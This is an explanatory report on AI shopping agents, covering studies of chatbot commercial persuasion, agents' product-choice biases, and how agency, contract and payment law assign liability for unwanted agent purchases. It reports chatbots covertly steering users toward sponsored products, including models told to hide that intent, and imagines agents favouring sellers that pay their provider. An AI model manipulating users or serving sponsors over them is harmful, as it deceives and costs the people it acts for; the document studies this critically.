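People can fail to notice that they are being steered even when they do the shopping themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers choose an ebook from a selection in which a fifth of the books were randomly marked as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored book, which is close to chance. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did. The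 results were similar for all five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Labels and a warning made no significant difference.

Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported any bias. When the researchers told the models to hide their intent, that share fell to 14.6%, while 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book.

The models persuaded people partly by making the alternatives sound worse. They added caveats to other books or described them in a few flat words, and these tactics predicted whether people chose a sponsored book better than praise did. If an agent shows users the offers it rejected and writes the descriptions itself, those offers may likewise look worse than they are. Prices, delivery times and sellers' names would be harder to distort.

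It's less clear that the readers ended up with worse books. When they could swap their book for $1, those who had faced persuasion kept it about as often as the others. Learning about the sponsorship lowered the share who kept their book by only about 5 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues show that a chatbot can redirect choices without people noticing, but not that people regret the result. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cautions more generally against treating a model's selections as a measure of what benefits a person.

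When nudged to favour a sponsor, GPT-4o brought up the sponsored airline in 79 of 100 trials in which the user had asked to book a different one. Presenting the options in a table may help. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request for one countered sponsored recommendations in twelve models. Users have no chance to make that request when an agent buys unattended.

None of these experiments compared users who saw only the result with users who also saw the rejected offers, but users probably couldn't detect most of these biases from results alone. Researchers found them by shuffling pages and repeating the same choice hundreds of times. Someone who buys toner receives one cartridge and can't tell from it that the agent chose it because it was in the top row.

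### How people choose for themselves

Position and labels sway human shoppers too. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) summarises research showing that people look more often at the middle shelves and the centre of a display, and choose a product more often when it takes up more of the shelf. Evaluations should therefore compare agents with real shoppers rather than perfect ones.

For this comparison, Cherep and colleagues gave 30 people 50 choices each from the same product pairs. The figures are the percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen.

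| Feature | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | 5.0 | 61.8 | 46.7 |
| Lower price | 9.4 | 24.5 | 32.5 |
| Added sales message | 9.9 | 13.4 | 37.2 |

GPT-5 responded to sales messages much as people did but relied far more on ratings. This may be reasonable, because the agents knew nothing about the user and had little other information. People have their own tastes, which would weaken the effect of any rating. However, Cherep and colleagues cite research showing that customer ratings often correlate poorly with objective measures of quality, so an agent that treats them as decisive may often pick the wrong product.

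The human figures are also averages over 30 people, whose individual leanings may partly cancel out, whereas a model's leanings affect everyone who uses it. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, Allouah and colleagues found that the model's most frequent choice of office lamp switched from one brand to another, even though the lamps and the request were the same. They also found that its slight bias against the top row became a clear preference for it.

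## Whether the user is bound by a purchase they did not want

A seller who receives an order from a shopping agent will expect the user to honour it, even if the agent chose badly. Under current American law, the buyer in the toner example would probably have to honour the $122 order, at least if the seller had no reason to doubt it. A buyer who is bound by an order can still sometimes get the money back through a refund or a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment after the cardholder disputes it.

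Courts have barely considered the arguments for and against holding the user to the purchase. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court's remark that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents.

### What a human assistant could have bought

Agency law deals with people who act for others. The person who gives the task is the principal, and the person who carries it out is the legal agent. American judges often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which summarizes these rules but isn't a statute.

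Suppose the user had sent a human assistant to reorder the toner, with the same words and the same $150 limit. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the assistant has actual authority to take an action if, when taking it, they reasonably believe from what the user has communicated that the user wants them to. Express authority covers what the user spelled out, such as buying the $62 cartridge. Implied authority covers whatever else the assistant reasonably understands the task to need.

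In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) illustrate implied authority with someone who tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail without naming a carrier. The agent may choose one. If the limit is $100 and the document must arrive by 10 a.m., the agent probably has authority to pay UPS $95 even though the Postal Service charges $75.

The toner assistant has a weaker case, because nobody asked for speed. If the usual cartridge had sold out, buying an inexpensive substitute might be within the assistant's implied authority. The combination of a different cartridge, a new seller and $34 for delivery is harder to justify, unless the assistant knew that the printer was empty. The $150 limit doesn't settle the matter, because setting a spending limit isn't the same as consenting to every order under it.

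Actual authority depends on what the agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted, which isn't always what the principal did want. If the user already has a spare cartridge and the assistant has no way of knowing, an ordinary $62 reorder is unwanted but authorised. Under the Restatement, authority can also end without a new instruction, when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. An assistant who learns that the user has replaced the printer no longer has authority to order cartridges for the old one.

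FBT Gibbons points out that a court can judge a human's inference against shared commercial habits, but will find it harder to judge one that came from a ranking formula or a statistical model. A court could perhaps ask what a reasonable person with the same information would have understood, which would at least avoid deciding what the software believed.

### What the seller could reasonably believe

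Apparent authority protects outsiders who deal with an agent. It exists when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent has authority. FBT Gibbons at one point uses the term for implied authority, which is different because it depends on the agent's own reasonable belief.

A private limit therefore doesn't protect the user from a seller who has no way of knowing about it. Riedl and Desai give the example of an employee whose title is vice-president of operations. A supplier who sees the title on a business card and a purchase order may be able to hold the company to a large contract, even if the company never gave the employee the power to sign it.

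The table applies both kinds of authority to a human assistant who carries the user's card. The answers are estimates, because a court would consider all the circumstances.

| Order | Actual authority | Apparent authority |
|---|---|---|
| The usual cartridge, usual store, $62 | Yes, express | Yes |
| The usual cartridge, usual store, $66 | Probably, implied | Yes |
| The substitute with overnight delivery, $122 | Doubtful | Probably |
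| An order for $160, above the limit | No | Probably, if the seller doesn't know the limit |
| 30 cartridges for a home address, $1,860 | No | Doubtful, because the seller has reason to wonder |

Either actual or apparent authority is enough to bind the user to the seller. If the assistant had only apparent authority, the user would still owe the seller but could complain to the assistant, who has a duty to act only within their actual authority.

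The merchant's belief is harder to trace to the user when a shopping agent makes the purchase. FBT Gibbons notes that a merchant may see only a request from an agent that some platform recognises, so the signals that reassure the merchant come from the provider. The merchant could reply that the user linked the card and the account.

A store may not know that an agent is using its ordinary pages, and so may have no belief about the agent's authority. The Restatement has a separate rule that may apply here. People who intentionally or carelessly lead a seller to believe that a purchase is on their account can be liable if the seller justifiably relies on that belief and suffers a loss as a result. A seller that ships toner after receiving a valid payment from the user's card seems to fit this rule, although the user would deny having been careless.

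### Keeping the cartridge

A user can also become bound after the purchase, by ratifying it. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* quotes the Restatement's definition of ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", which gives the act the same effect as if the agent had held actual authority. In *Ratification*, DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, describes it as a unilateral expression of assent by the principal. DeMott considers the doctrine useful in practice but "somewhat ragged" in theory.

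If the toner buyer sees the $122 total and installs the cartridge anyway, they have probably ratified the order. It's less clear whether they have ratified it if they install the cartridge without having seen the bill. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Ratification* requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by someone who knows all the relevant events. A buyer who didn't know about the $34 delivery charge could argue that they never approved it.

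However, users can't approve the cartridge and reject the delivery charge, because the Restatement doesn't allow a principal to ratify only part of a single transaction. This is awkward for users, who may well want only part of what an agent did.

The law also limits whose acts a person can ratify. In a case about an unsolicited text message, the Ninth Circuit held that companies couldn't ratify the act of a marketer that was neither their agent nor claiming to be one. If software can't be an agent in law, ratification may not strictly apply to its purchases. But a buyer who knowingly keeps and uses the goods would probably have to pay for them under ordinary contract law.

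### Whether software can be an agent in law

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons, in which the agent consents to act for the principal and under the principal's control. Software is not a person and can't consent. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, concludes that a computer program "cannot be an agent, even when serving an intermediary function". A comment in the Restatement likewise treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. On this view, the $122 order is the user's own.

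Riedl and Desai, a computer scientist and a law professor, accept that a software agent isn't the same as a human one. They would still apply agency rules by analogy, because those rules developed over centuries to deal with representatives whose instructions are incomplete. They expect courts may draw on those rules too.

The analogy is more persuasive when the software has more discretion. If a user picks the product, seller and price and the software only completes the checkout, "instrument" is a fair description. The word fits less well when the software compares sellers, judges substitutes and decides how urgently the user needs toner, which is where FBT Gibbons says the authority problem starts.

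But the analogy leaves out an important part of agency law, the agent's own liability. When a human agent with a $100 limit spends $150, Riedl and Desai explain, the agent may have to pay the extra $50. So the law can protect an innocent seller without making the principal bear the loss. An AI agent has no money of its own, so the loss falls on the user, the seller or the provider.

If the seller knew nothing of the user's limits, treating the software as an agent or as an instrument will usually produce the same result, because apparent authority binds the user whenever the seller reasonably believed the agent was authorized. The results differ when the seller had reason to doubt the order, for example because it had received a mandate with a lower limit. Under agency rules, the seller could then no longer reasonably rely on the agent's authority. If the software is only an instrument, the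 user would need some other argument, such as mistake, to avoid being bound.

The provider could also be the legal agent. As a company, it can consent to act for someone, and the AI agent would then be its instrument. Giving the relationship another name in the terms of service wouldn't settle the matter, because the parties' label isn't controlling under the Restatement. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that providers may disclaim responsibility for transactions between users and merchants, but that courts might refuse to enforce a disclaimer that put all of that responsibility on the user.

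### Loyalty to the user

If the provider were legally the user's agent, it would owe the user a duty of loyalty. Under the Restatement, it would have to act for the user's benefit in everything connected with the relationship, and it could not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the user's transactions.

Riedl and Desai describe a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, but buys it at $450 because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The agent stayed within budget and delivered the item, so the user may never learn that a lower price existed. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. It is an open question who would be liable if an AI agent did it.

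The duty distinguishes two versions of the toner order that would look the same to the user. In the first, the agent misjudged how urgently the user needed toner. In the second, it passed over the usual cartridge, which another store sold for $70, because the new seller paid the provider a commission. The user would probably owe the seller $122 in both cases, but only the second involves disloyalty.

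Fees from merchants would be a problem if the duty applied. Meta, for example, hopes to fund its free Muse agent with transaction fees. The principal can consent to such fees, but only if the agent acts in good faith and discloses every fact that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also cover either a specific transaction or a specified type of transaction that could reasonably be expected. A sentence about "partners" deep in the terms of service might not meet these requirements.

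An agent can also be disloyal without any payment. Riedl and Desai imagine one that picks a more expensive record player because the seller opposes animal cruelty, a value the developer trained into the model. They also note that OpenAI's February 2025 rules for its models put instructions from the platform and the developer above the user's. A company could therefore tell a shopping agent to favour certain sellers without the user knowing. Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to be loyal to their users within the law, as well as helpful, honest and harmless.

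Other laws may cover some of these cases even if no duty of loyalty applies. The Future of Privacy Forum says that a provider may violate antitrust or consumer protection law if it favours its own goods or requires sellers to pay to be listed.

### Telling the seller about the agent

Agency law also encourages agents to disclose whom they act for. If an authorised agent does so, the contract binds only the seller and the principal, but if the agent hides the principal's existence, the seller can hold the agent to the contract too. Riedl and Desai argue that AI agents should likewise identify themselves and their users, so that sellers can decide whether to deal with them. A restaurant might accept a booking from an agent acting for a regular customer but refuse one from a bot that resells tables.

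They expect existing technology to handle most of this in online shopping, because a store's direct software connection requires identity and payment details. But most agent orders in Forter's latest count came through stores' ordinary pages. These stores would still receive a name and a card number, but they might not be able to tell that software had placed the order.

### Contracts that no person reviewed

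American statutes have recognised purchases by software for more than 25 years. *The New United States Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (Gabriel, 2000) reports that state commissioners issued the act as a model law in the summer of 1999. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it.

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, without an individual's review. The definition covers a shopping agent that buys while its user is away, but it doesn't make the software an agent in law. The drafters' comments call an electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it. The drafters also considered that programs might one day act autonomously and not just automatically, and left courts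 to interpret the definition accordingly.

Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual was aware of the agents' actions or the resulting terms. An individual can also form a contract with someone else's electronic agent. The toner buyer therefore can't get out of the order just because no person looked at it.

Section 14 doesn't establish that this order was the user's, though. Under section 9, an electronic record belongs to a person if it was that person's act, and a court can consider the surrounding circumstances. A seller would argue that the agent was the user's tool, so its order was the user's act. The user would reply that they chose the tool but not the substitute. The seller's argument is stronger under the drafters' comments.

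### The narrow exit for errors

The Future of Privacy Forum describes section 10 of the Act as a significant exception. It reads the section as letting individuals cancel a shopping agent's transactions if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, even their own.

Section 10(2) of the statute covers only an "error made by the individual" in dealing with "the electronic agent of another person", and the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error* likewise requires the error to be the individual's own. For example, a shopper who types 10 instead of 1 on a store's website that has no review page can cancel if they promptly tell the seller, take reasonable steps to return the goods and haven't used or benefited from them.

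The toner buyer typed nothing wrong, and the buyer's own agent, not the buyer, dealt with the store. On a natural reading, section 10(2) therefore does not cover this order, though there are two ways to argue that it does.

If the agent is the user's tool, its error might count as the user's error at the store's checkout. But many stores show an order summary before payment, which gives the agent a chance to correct the order even if no person sees the page. A court might also decide that choosing a doubtful substitute is poor judgment rather than an error.

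Alternatively, the shopping agent might count as the provider's electronic agent, so that the user was dealing with "another person's" system when giving the instruction. This could help someone who meant to set a limit of $150 but typed $1,500, if the agent never let them check it. This argument is most plausible when the store also provides the agent, because otherwise the user would be cancelling a separate merchant's sale over a flaw in somebody else's software. It still requires a mistake by the user, and an incomplete instruction like "the usual toner" may not be one.

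Even a buyer who qualified might not recover everything they paid. They could return the cartridge, but the seller could argue that the buyer had already received the benefit of the $34 delivery.

If section 10(2) doesn't apply, the Maine Legislature's *Effect of Change or Error* refers the parties to other law, including the law of mistake, and to their contract. When only one party was mistaken, American courts usually let that party cancel the contract if the other side knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Neither condition seems to apply to the purchase of an $88 cartridge with fast delivery.

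The Future of Privacy Forum is right that companies can't remove the protection by contract, as Maine's statute expressly forbids it. But if the protection doesn't extend to errors by the user's own agent, it gives providers less reason to add confirmation prompts than the Forum suggests.

### Unexpected results in other countries

Courts outside the United States have dealt with two well-known disputes over automated systems, though neither involved an AI agent buying something for a consumer.

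In *Quoine v B2C2*, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore left very few orders on the market. The trading firm B2C2 had programmed its software to use a preset price when orders were scarce. The software sold ether at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market price. The exchange matched the orders automatically, but Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

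In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 by four to one. Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 should not be able to exploit. The majority held that the knowledge that counted was the knowledge of the programmer who wrote B2C2's software, and he had not expected anyone to trade at those prices by mistake. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought it enough that any honest trader who learned of the trades would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

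The toner buyer would lose under either approach, because $122 isn't an absurd price for getting a cartridge by tomorrow. The programs in *Quoine* were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same result. A programmer's expectations are a less useful guide to what a shopping agent will do, and the trial judge in *Quoine* suggested the law might have to develop for systems with something like a mind of their own.

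In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot had told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight, although the airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this idea in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

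The tribunal in *Moffatt* found that Air Canada had carelessly given false information. It did not rule on whether software had formed a contract. The decision is sometimes read more broadly, to mean that whoever uses an AI system must answer for it, which would count against the toner buyer. But Air Canada put the chatbot on its own website and could have corrected it, and in delegated purchasing the company in that position is the provider. *Moffatt* therefore supports holding providers responsible for what their agents tell users at least as much as it supports holding users to what the agents buy.

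The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, deals with unexpected results more directly. It has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, the law attributes them to the person who uses the system to carry them out, and that person can't avoid this solely because the outcome was unexpected.

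Under an exception in Article 8, the other side can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Because it's enough that the other side should have known, the exception is closer to Mance's dissent than to the majority's focus on one programmer. The 30 cartridges might meet both conditions. The $122 order probably meets neither, since a user who leaves the choice to an agent can expect an occasional substitute, and the seller has no way to know what this user usually buys.

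### A user's permission and a store's permission

A store doesn't have to accept an agent, even when the user's instruction is clear. Amazon objected to Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity that includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon (2025) complained in a letter that Perplexity was deliberately hiding the assistant's identity when it visited the store, and then sued. Perplexity answered that Amazon didn't believe in people's right to have "an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf", according to Customer Experience Dive.

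In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's protected systems. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Perplexity also had to delete customer data that the agents had collected from password-protected pages. Perplexity appealed the next day.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on August 4. Amazon had relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. The judges held that Amazon was unlikely to win on this ground because the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", although Perplexity had publicly compared it to an employee.

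This reasoning resembles the view that software is the user's instrument, but it doesn't establish that users must pay for whatever their agents buy. The court limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" on the facts before it and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, and the court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relying on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. Muse users saw a message that began, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates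 Amazon's Conditions of Use".

Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon has a commercial interest in keeping shoppers on its pages, but a store may also have good reasons to know when software is using a customer's account.

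The move to contract law may put users at more legal risk than the original claim did. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said its decision doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He worries that people could unintentionally break such terms if they don't check whether each site they visit allows agents.

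A store's ban can also change what an agent buys. If the toner buyer's usual store had blocked their agent, the agent could have finished the task only by buying from another seller.

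## Who pays for an unwanted purchase

A buyer who is legally bound by an order can still ask their bank or card company to reverse the payment. FBT Gibbons notes that a court may ask what the user authorised and how reasonably the merchant relied on the order. A payment company doesn't decide whether there was a contract. It has to fit the complaint into an existing category, such as an unauthorised payment, disputed merchandise or user error, and the main issue is usually whether the payment was authorised. The toner buyer could therefore get a refund even after losing in court, or be refused one despite having a decent legal argument.

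Returning the cartridge is usually simpler than disputing the charge. A seller that accepts returns might refund the $88 but keep the $34 for delivery, since the courier has already delivered it. A dispute matters more if the seller refuses returns or the buyer wants all $122 back. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that the grounds for a dispute differ between credit and debit cards, so the buyer's options depend on which one the agent used.

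### Debit cards

A debit card takes money straight from the user's bank account. In the United States, these payments fall under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

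The toner buyer would struggle to meet the last condition, because they received a cartridge that presumably fits their printer. A larger obstacle is that a transfer isn't unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the means of access to the account, such as a card or login. This rule stops applying once the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that sells chargeback software, reports that the Bureau's official commentary applies this rule to family members and co-workers. If one of them exceeds the consumer's limits, the consumer is fully liable until the consumer tells the bank. With a debit card, the bank could therefore hold the user liable for the $122 payment, and even for a $160 payment that exceeded the $150 limit. A user whose card was stolen would owe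 at most $50 if they reported it within two business days.

Telling the bank protects the user only against later payments. Removing the card from the agent's settings may not be enough, because the rule depends on whether the user has told the bank, not the provider.

Banks must also correct certain errors, such as a transfer for the wrong amount. If the seller had charged $142 for a $122 order, the user could report the error. But the Bureau's list of errors includes nothing about goods the consumer didn't want.

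Regulation E still gives the user some procedural protection. The bank must investigate promptly, can't insist that the user contact the merchant first and can't increase the user's liability because they were careless. The Bureau faulted one institution for summarily denying disputes when customers had bought from the same merchant before. The toner buyer can therefore expect an investigation, but the bank will probably deny the claim.

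The rule also treats a stolen login differently from a deceived agent. If a criminal hacks a company that holds the user's card details and uses them to pay, the Bureau considers the transfer unauthorised. If a fake store persuades the agent to pay, the agent itself starts the transfer, using access the user gave it. The bank could then argue that the user is liable, although a criminal caused the loss in both cases. Arzu Abbasova asks who should bear such losses in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the British security think tank RUSI in December 2026.

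### Whether software counts as a "person"

Goodwin considers disputes between users and their banks "largely settled". In its view, users who give their credentials to another person or an AI agent are responsible for the resulting payments, unless they had told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures.

Banks are less sure. The Consumer Bankers Association's *CBA Releases White Paper Examining Agentic AI* lists how both main payment statutes apply to agents among the potential gaps in the law. According to Chargeflow, the white paper questions whether an AI agent is a "person" to whom a consumer can give access under Regulation E. Chargeflow found no Bureau guidance on this as of November 2026.

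Whether software counts as a person may matter less than it seems. If it doesn't, someone else must have started the $122 transfer. If the user started it, acting through a tool, the transfer can't be unauthorised, because nobody else made it. If the provider started it, the exclusion applies again, because the provider is a company, and so a person in law, and the user gave it access to the card. To win, the user would have to show that the provider started the payment without ever receiving access. The user might be able to argue this if the provider held only a token (a substitute for the card number), but a token that can start payments looks a lot like access.

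Goodwin is therefore probably right about the result for an order like the toner, though no regulator has confirmed it. In *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, FBT Gibbons similarly argues that a consumer may have no claim under Regulation E when an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. The firm blames a framework built for "a two-party world". That explanation is only partly convincing, because the rule about handing over access expressly deals with a third person. But handing over access is more common with agents, since everyone who lets one buy unattended has to give it some way to pay, and few people lend a co-worker their debit card.

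In August 2025, the Bureau began reconsidering who may access a consumer's financial data as their representative, and whether the representative should owe the consumer a fiduciary duty. FBT Gibbons says this could affect which AI companies can offer shopping agents, but wouldn't settle who pays for a wrong purchase.

### Credit cards

Credit card payments fall under Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act and gives the toner buyer two possible arguments.

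The first is that the agent had no authority to make the payment. Goodwin explains that a credit card payment is authorised if the person who started it had actual, implied or apparent authority. The $122 payment probably passes this test, and the $160 payment might too if the seller never saw the user's limit. Chargeflow reports that, according to the bankers' white paper, apparent authority is as unclear for AI agents as the word "person". If the user won, they would owe at most $50.

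The second argument is that a cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, whether or not the agent had authority to buy them. Goodwin thinks this gives consumers more room to back out of an agent's purchase than they have with a debit card. According to Chargeflow, the cardholder must complain within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and the issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most.

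The user still has a weak case over the toner order. The agent ordered a particular substitute with overnight delivery, and that is what arrived. The user could refuse the parcel and say they never accepted the goods, but the seller would reply that a buyer can't reject goods that match the order. The user would have a better claim if the cartridge had arrived three days late, because the seller would then have failed to deliver as agreed. But they couldn't complain about paying for overnight delivery, even though they never wanted it.

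### Why the merchant often pays

When a cardholder wins a dispute, the merchant bears the loss in practice, according to Goodwin. Regulation Z requires the issuer to credit the cardholder's account, but the issuer usually recovers the money through the card network from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant.

Suppose the cartridge costs the seller $60 and the courier charges $30, so the seller makes $32 on the $122 order. If the issuer reverses the whole payment and the cartridge never comes back, the seller loses $90. It would need the profit from three similar sales to cover that.

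A merchant may not find it worthwhile to contest a claim of this size, even a weak one. Merchants with too many chargebacks can also face penalties or lose their card payment processors. Large merchants, Goodwin notes, can use their contracts to pass the risk of disputes about authority to the agent's provider, but a small toner shop probably can't.

But the charge stands if the issuer decides that the payment was authorised and the goods arrived as ordered. FBT Gibbons expects whoever first fits the dispute into an existing category to have a large advantage, because the category determines what evidence counts. If the bank records the toner complaint as an unauthorised payment, the merchant has to show that the order was genuine, but if the bank records it as a complaint about merchandise, the merchant can show that the cartridge works.

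### Visa's rules for agent purchases

Card networks' dispute rules can give cardholders more protection than the law requires. These rules bind banks rather than shoppers. Visa says its rulebook governs the participation of its "financial institution clients", and the company refers cardholders with questions about a transaction to their card issuer.

The rules traditionally divide card payments into those the cardholder takes part in at the time and those the merchant starts later under an earlier permission, as with a subscription. FBT Gibbons argues that an unattended agent's purchase fits neither category. In the toner example, the usual store might be able to rely on an earlier payment by the user, but the new seller has never dealt with the user, who isn't there to approve the purchase.

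*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agent payments on April 18, 2026. Chargeflow reports that the October 24 edition of the rulebook makes the cardholder responsible for any action an agent's provider takes. TinyFish's company newsletter, *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, quotes Visa's wording as "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". These are secondary accounts from companies that sell products in this market, but they agree on the main point.

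If they are accurate, the rule makes it harder for the toner buyer to tell the issuer that the agent acted alone, but it can't take away the buyer's legal rights. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau says that network rules less protective than Regulation E don't change a bank's duties, and that no agreement can waive a consumer's rights under the Act. FBT Gibbons likewise says that banks can't contract around Regulation Z. Visa's rule therefore matters most where the law gives the user no right to a refund, as is probably true of the toner order.

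According to Chargeflow, the rules also require the provider to verify the cardholder's identity, get their consent, put an expiry date on instructions and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. The agent may use only criteria that the cardholder defined. In the toner case, the user set a price limit but never mentioned speed, so an agent that chose overnight delivery on its own might have broken Visa's rule, even though the cardholder remains responsible for the payment. Visa could disqualify a provider for misconduct, but this wouldn't refund the $34.

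Visa's rules have no separate procedure for disputes about agent purchases. TinyFish says neither Visa nor Mastercard has a public code for these disputes, and that a dispute file has no field for what the user allowed. PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf* reports that Visa is developing rules for them, partly because banks fear many calls from customers who say the agent misunderstood them. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* acknowledges that chargeback deadlines and evidence rules were "designed for human-speed commerce".

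### Mastercard, American Express and payments without chargebacks

Mastercard has made less of its position public. As of April 2026, its published transaction rules didn't mention AI agents, according to FBT Gibbons, so anyone handling a dispute had to reason from older rules on stored cards and authentication. The company deals with agents mainly through its Agent Pay programme, which Mastercard's *The Rails for Agentic Commerce* presents as part of the infrastructure for safe agent purchases. Chargeflow says Mastercard's published principles for these purchases require clear user intent, secure credentials and a verifiable agent, but don't settle who is liable. A toner buyer with a Mastercard would therefore have to rely on the ordinary grounds for a dispute.

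American Express has promised more. PYMNTS's *Payment Networks Ready Infrastructure for Agentic Commerce at Scale* reports that American Express's management described Agent Purchase Protection as an "industry-first commitment" to back purchases made by registered agents. American Express runs the network and issues many of its own cards, so it can absorb a loss without first getting other banks to agree. How much the promise helps the toner buyer depends on what counts as an agent's mistake. It is fairly easy to define protection against an agent that spends $160 despite a $150 limit, but much harder to define it for a $122 order that the user dislikes, because American Express would have to decide whether the agent chose badly or the user changed their mind.

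*Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, from the payment processor Worldpay, says that the division of liability between merchant, issuer and agent platform "remains largely unresolved" once a dispute goes beyond straightforward fraud.

An agent may also pay without a card. FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets software pay websites in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. The payments settle at once, and nobody has a right to a chargeback. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze or reverse a transfer, but they usually do so only at the request of a court or the police. If the agent had bought the toner this way, the user would have to ask the seller for a refund, with no guarantee of getting one. Many users wouldn't consider the payment method important, and might leave it to the agent.

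### The United Kingdom

Under British law, who pays depends more directly on what the payer consented to. According to Chargeflow, a payment is authorised under the Payment Services Regulations 2017 if the payer consented in the way they had agreed with their payment provider, usually a bank. Someone else can start the payment for them. If the payment was unauthorised, the payment provider usually bears the loss, unless the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

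A British toner buyer would therefore have to show that the order fell outside their consent. If they had agreed with the bank that an agent could spend up to the equivalent of $150 on printer supplies, the $122 payment would seem to fall within that consent. The buyer would have a better argument if the bank's terms required them to approve each payment and the agent had bypassed that step. An agreement that simply lets the agent pay is harder to apply, because it leaves unclear whether the buyer consented to every purchase or only to sensible ones.

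The British government acknowledged the problem in HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published on July 14. The Treasury said existing rules "may not fully facilitate the use of agentic AI", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Lewis Silkin's *HM Treasury consults on a future proof framework for payments* (2026) reports that the government also asked whether the current concepts of authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised transactions still work. The government wants Britain to lead the world in agent payments, which gives it reason to make them easier as well as safer. The consultation closed on October 6, and Chargeflow found no response from the Treasury as of November 16.

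Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, plans a regulatory framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In November, it also published guidance for companies that offer financial agents. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the regulator's main concern is agents that go beyond providing information to moving money. Some of these products may need the regulator's authorisation at launch.

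These questions are already practical in Britain. TinyFish reports that in July 2026 Visa announced live purchases by AI agents in Europe, using cards from more than 30 issuers, including Barclays and Lloyds.

The table shows the probable result for the $122 order under each set of rules, assuming the agent worked as designed, the seller knew nothing about what the user wanted and the cartridge arrived on time.

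| How the agent paid | Is the payment authorised? | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card | Probably, because the user gave the agent access | The user |
| US credit card | Probably, through apparent authority | The user, or the merchant if a dispute over the goods succeeds |
| American Express card, through a registered agent | Probably | American Express, if its protection covers a poor choice; otherwise as for other US credit cards |
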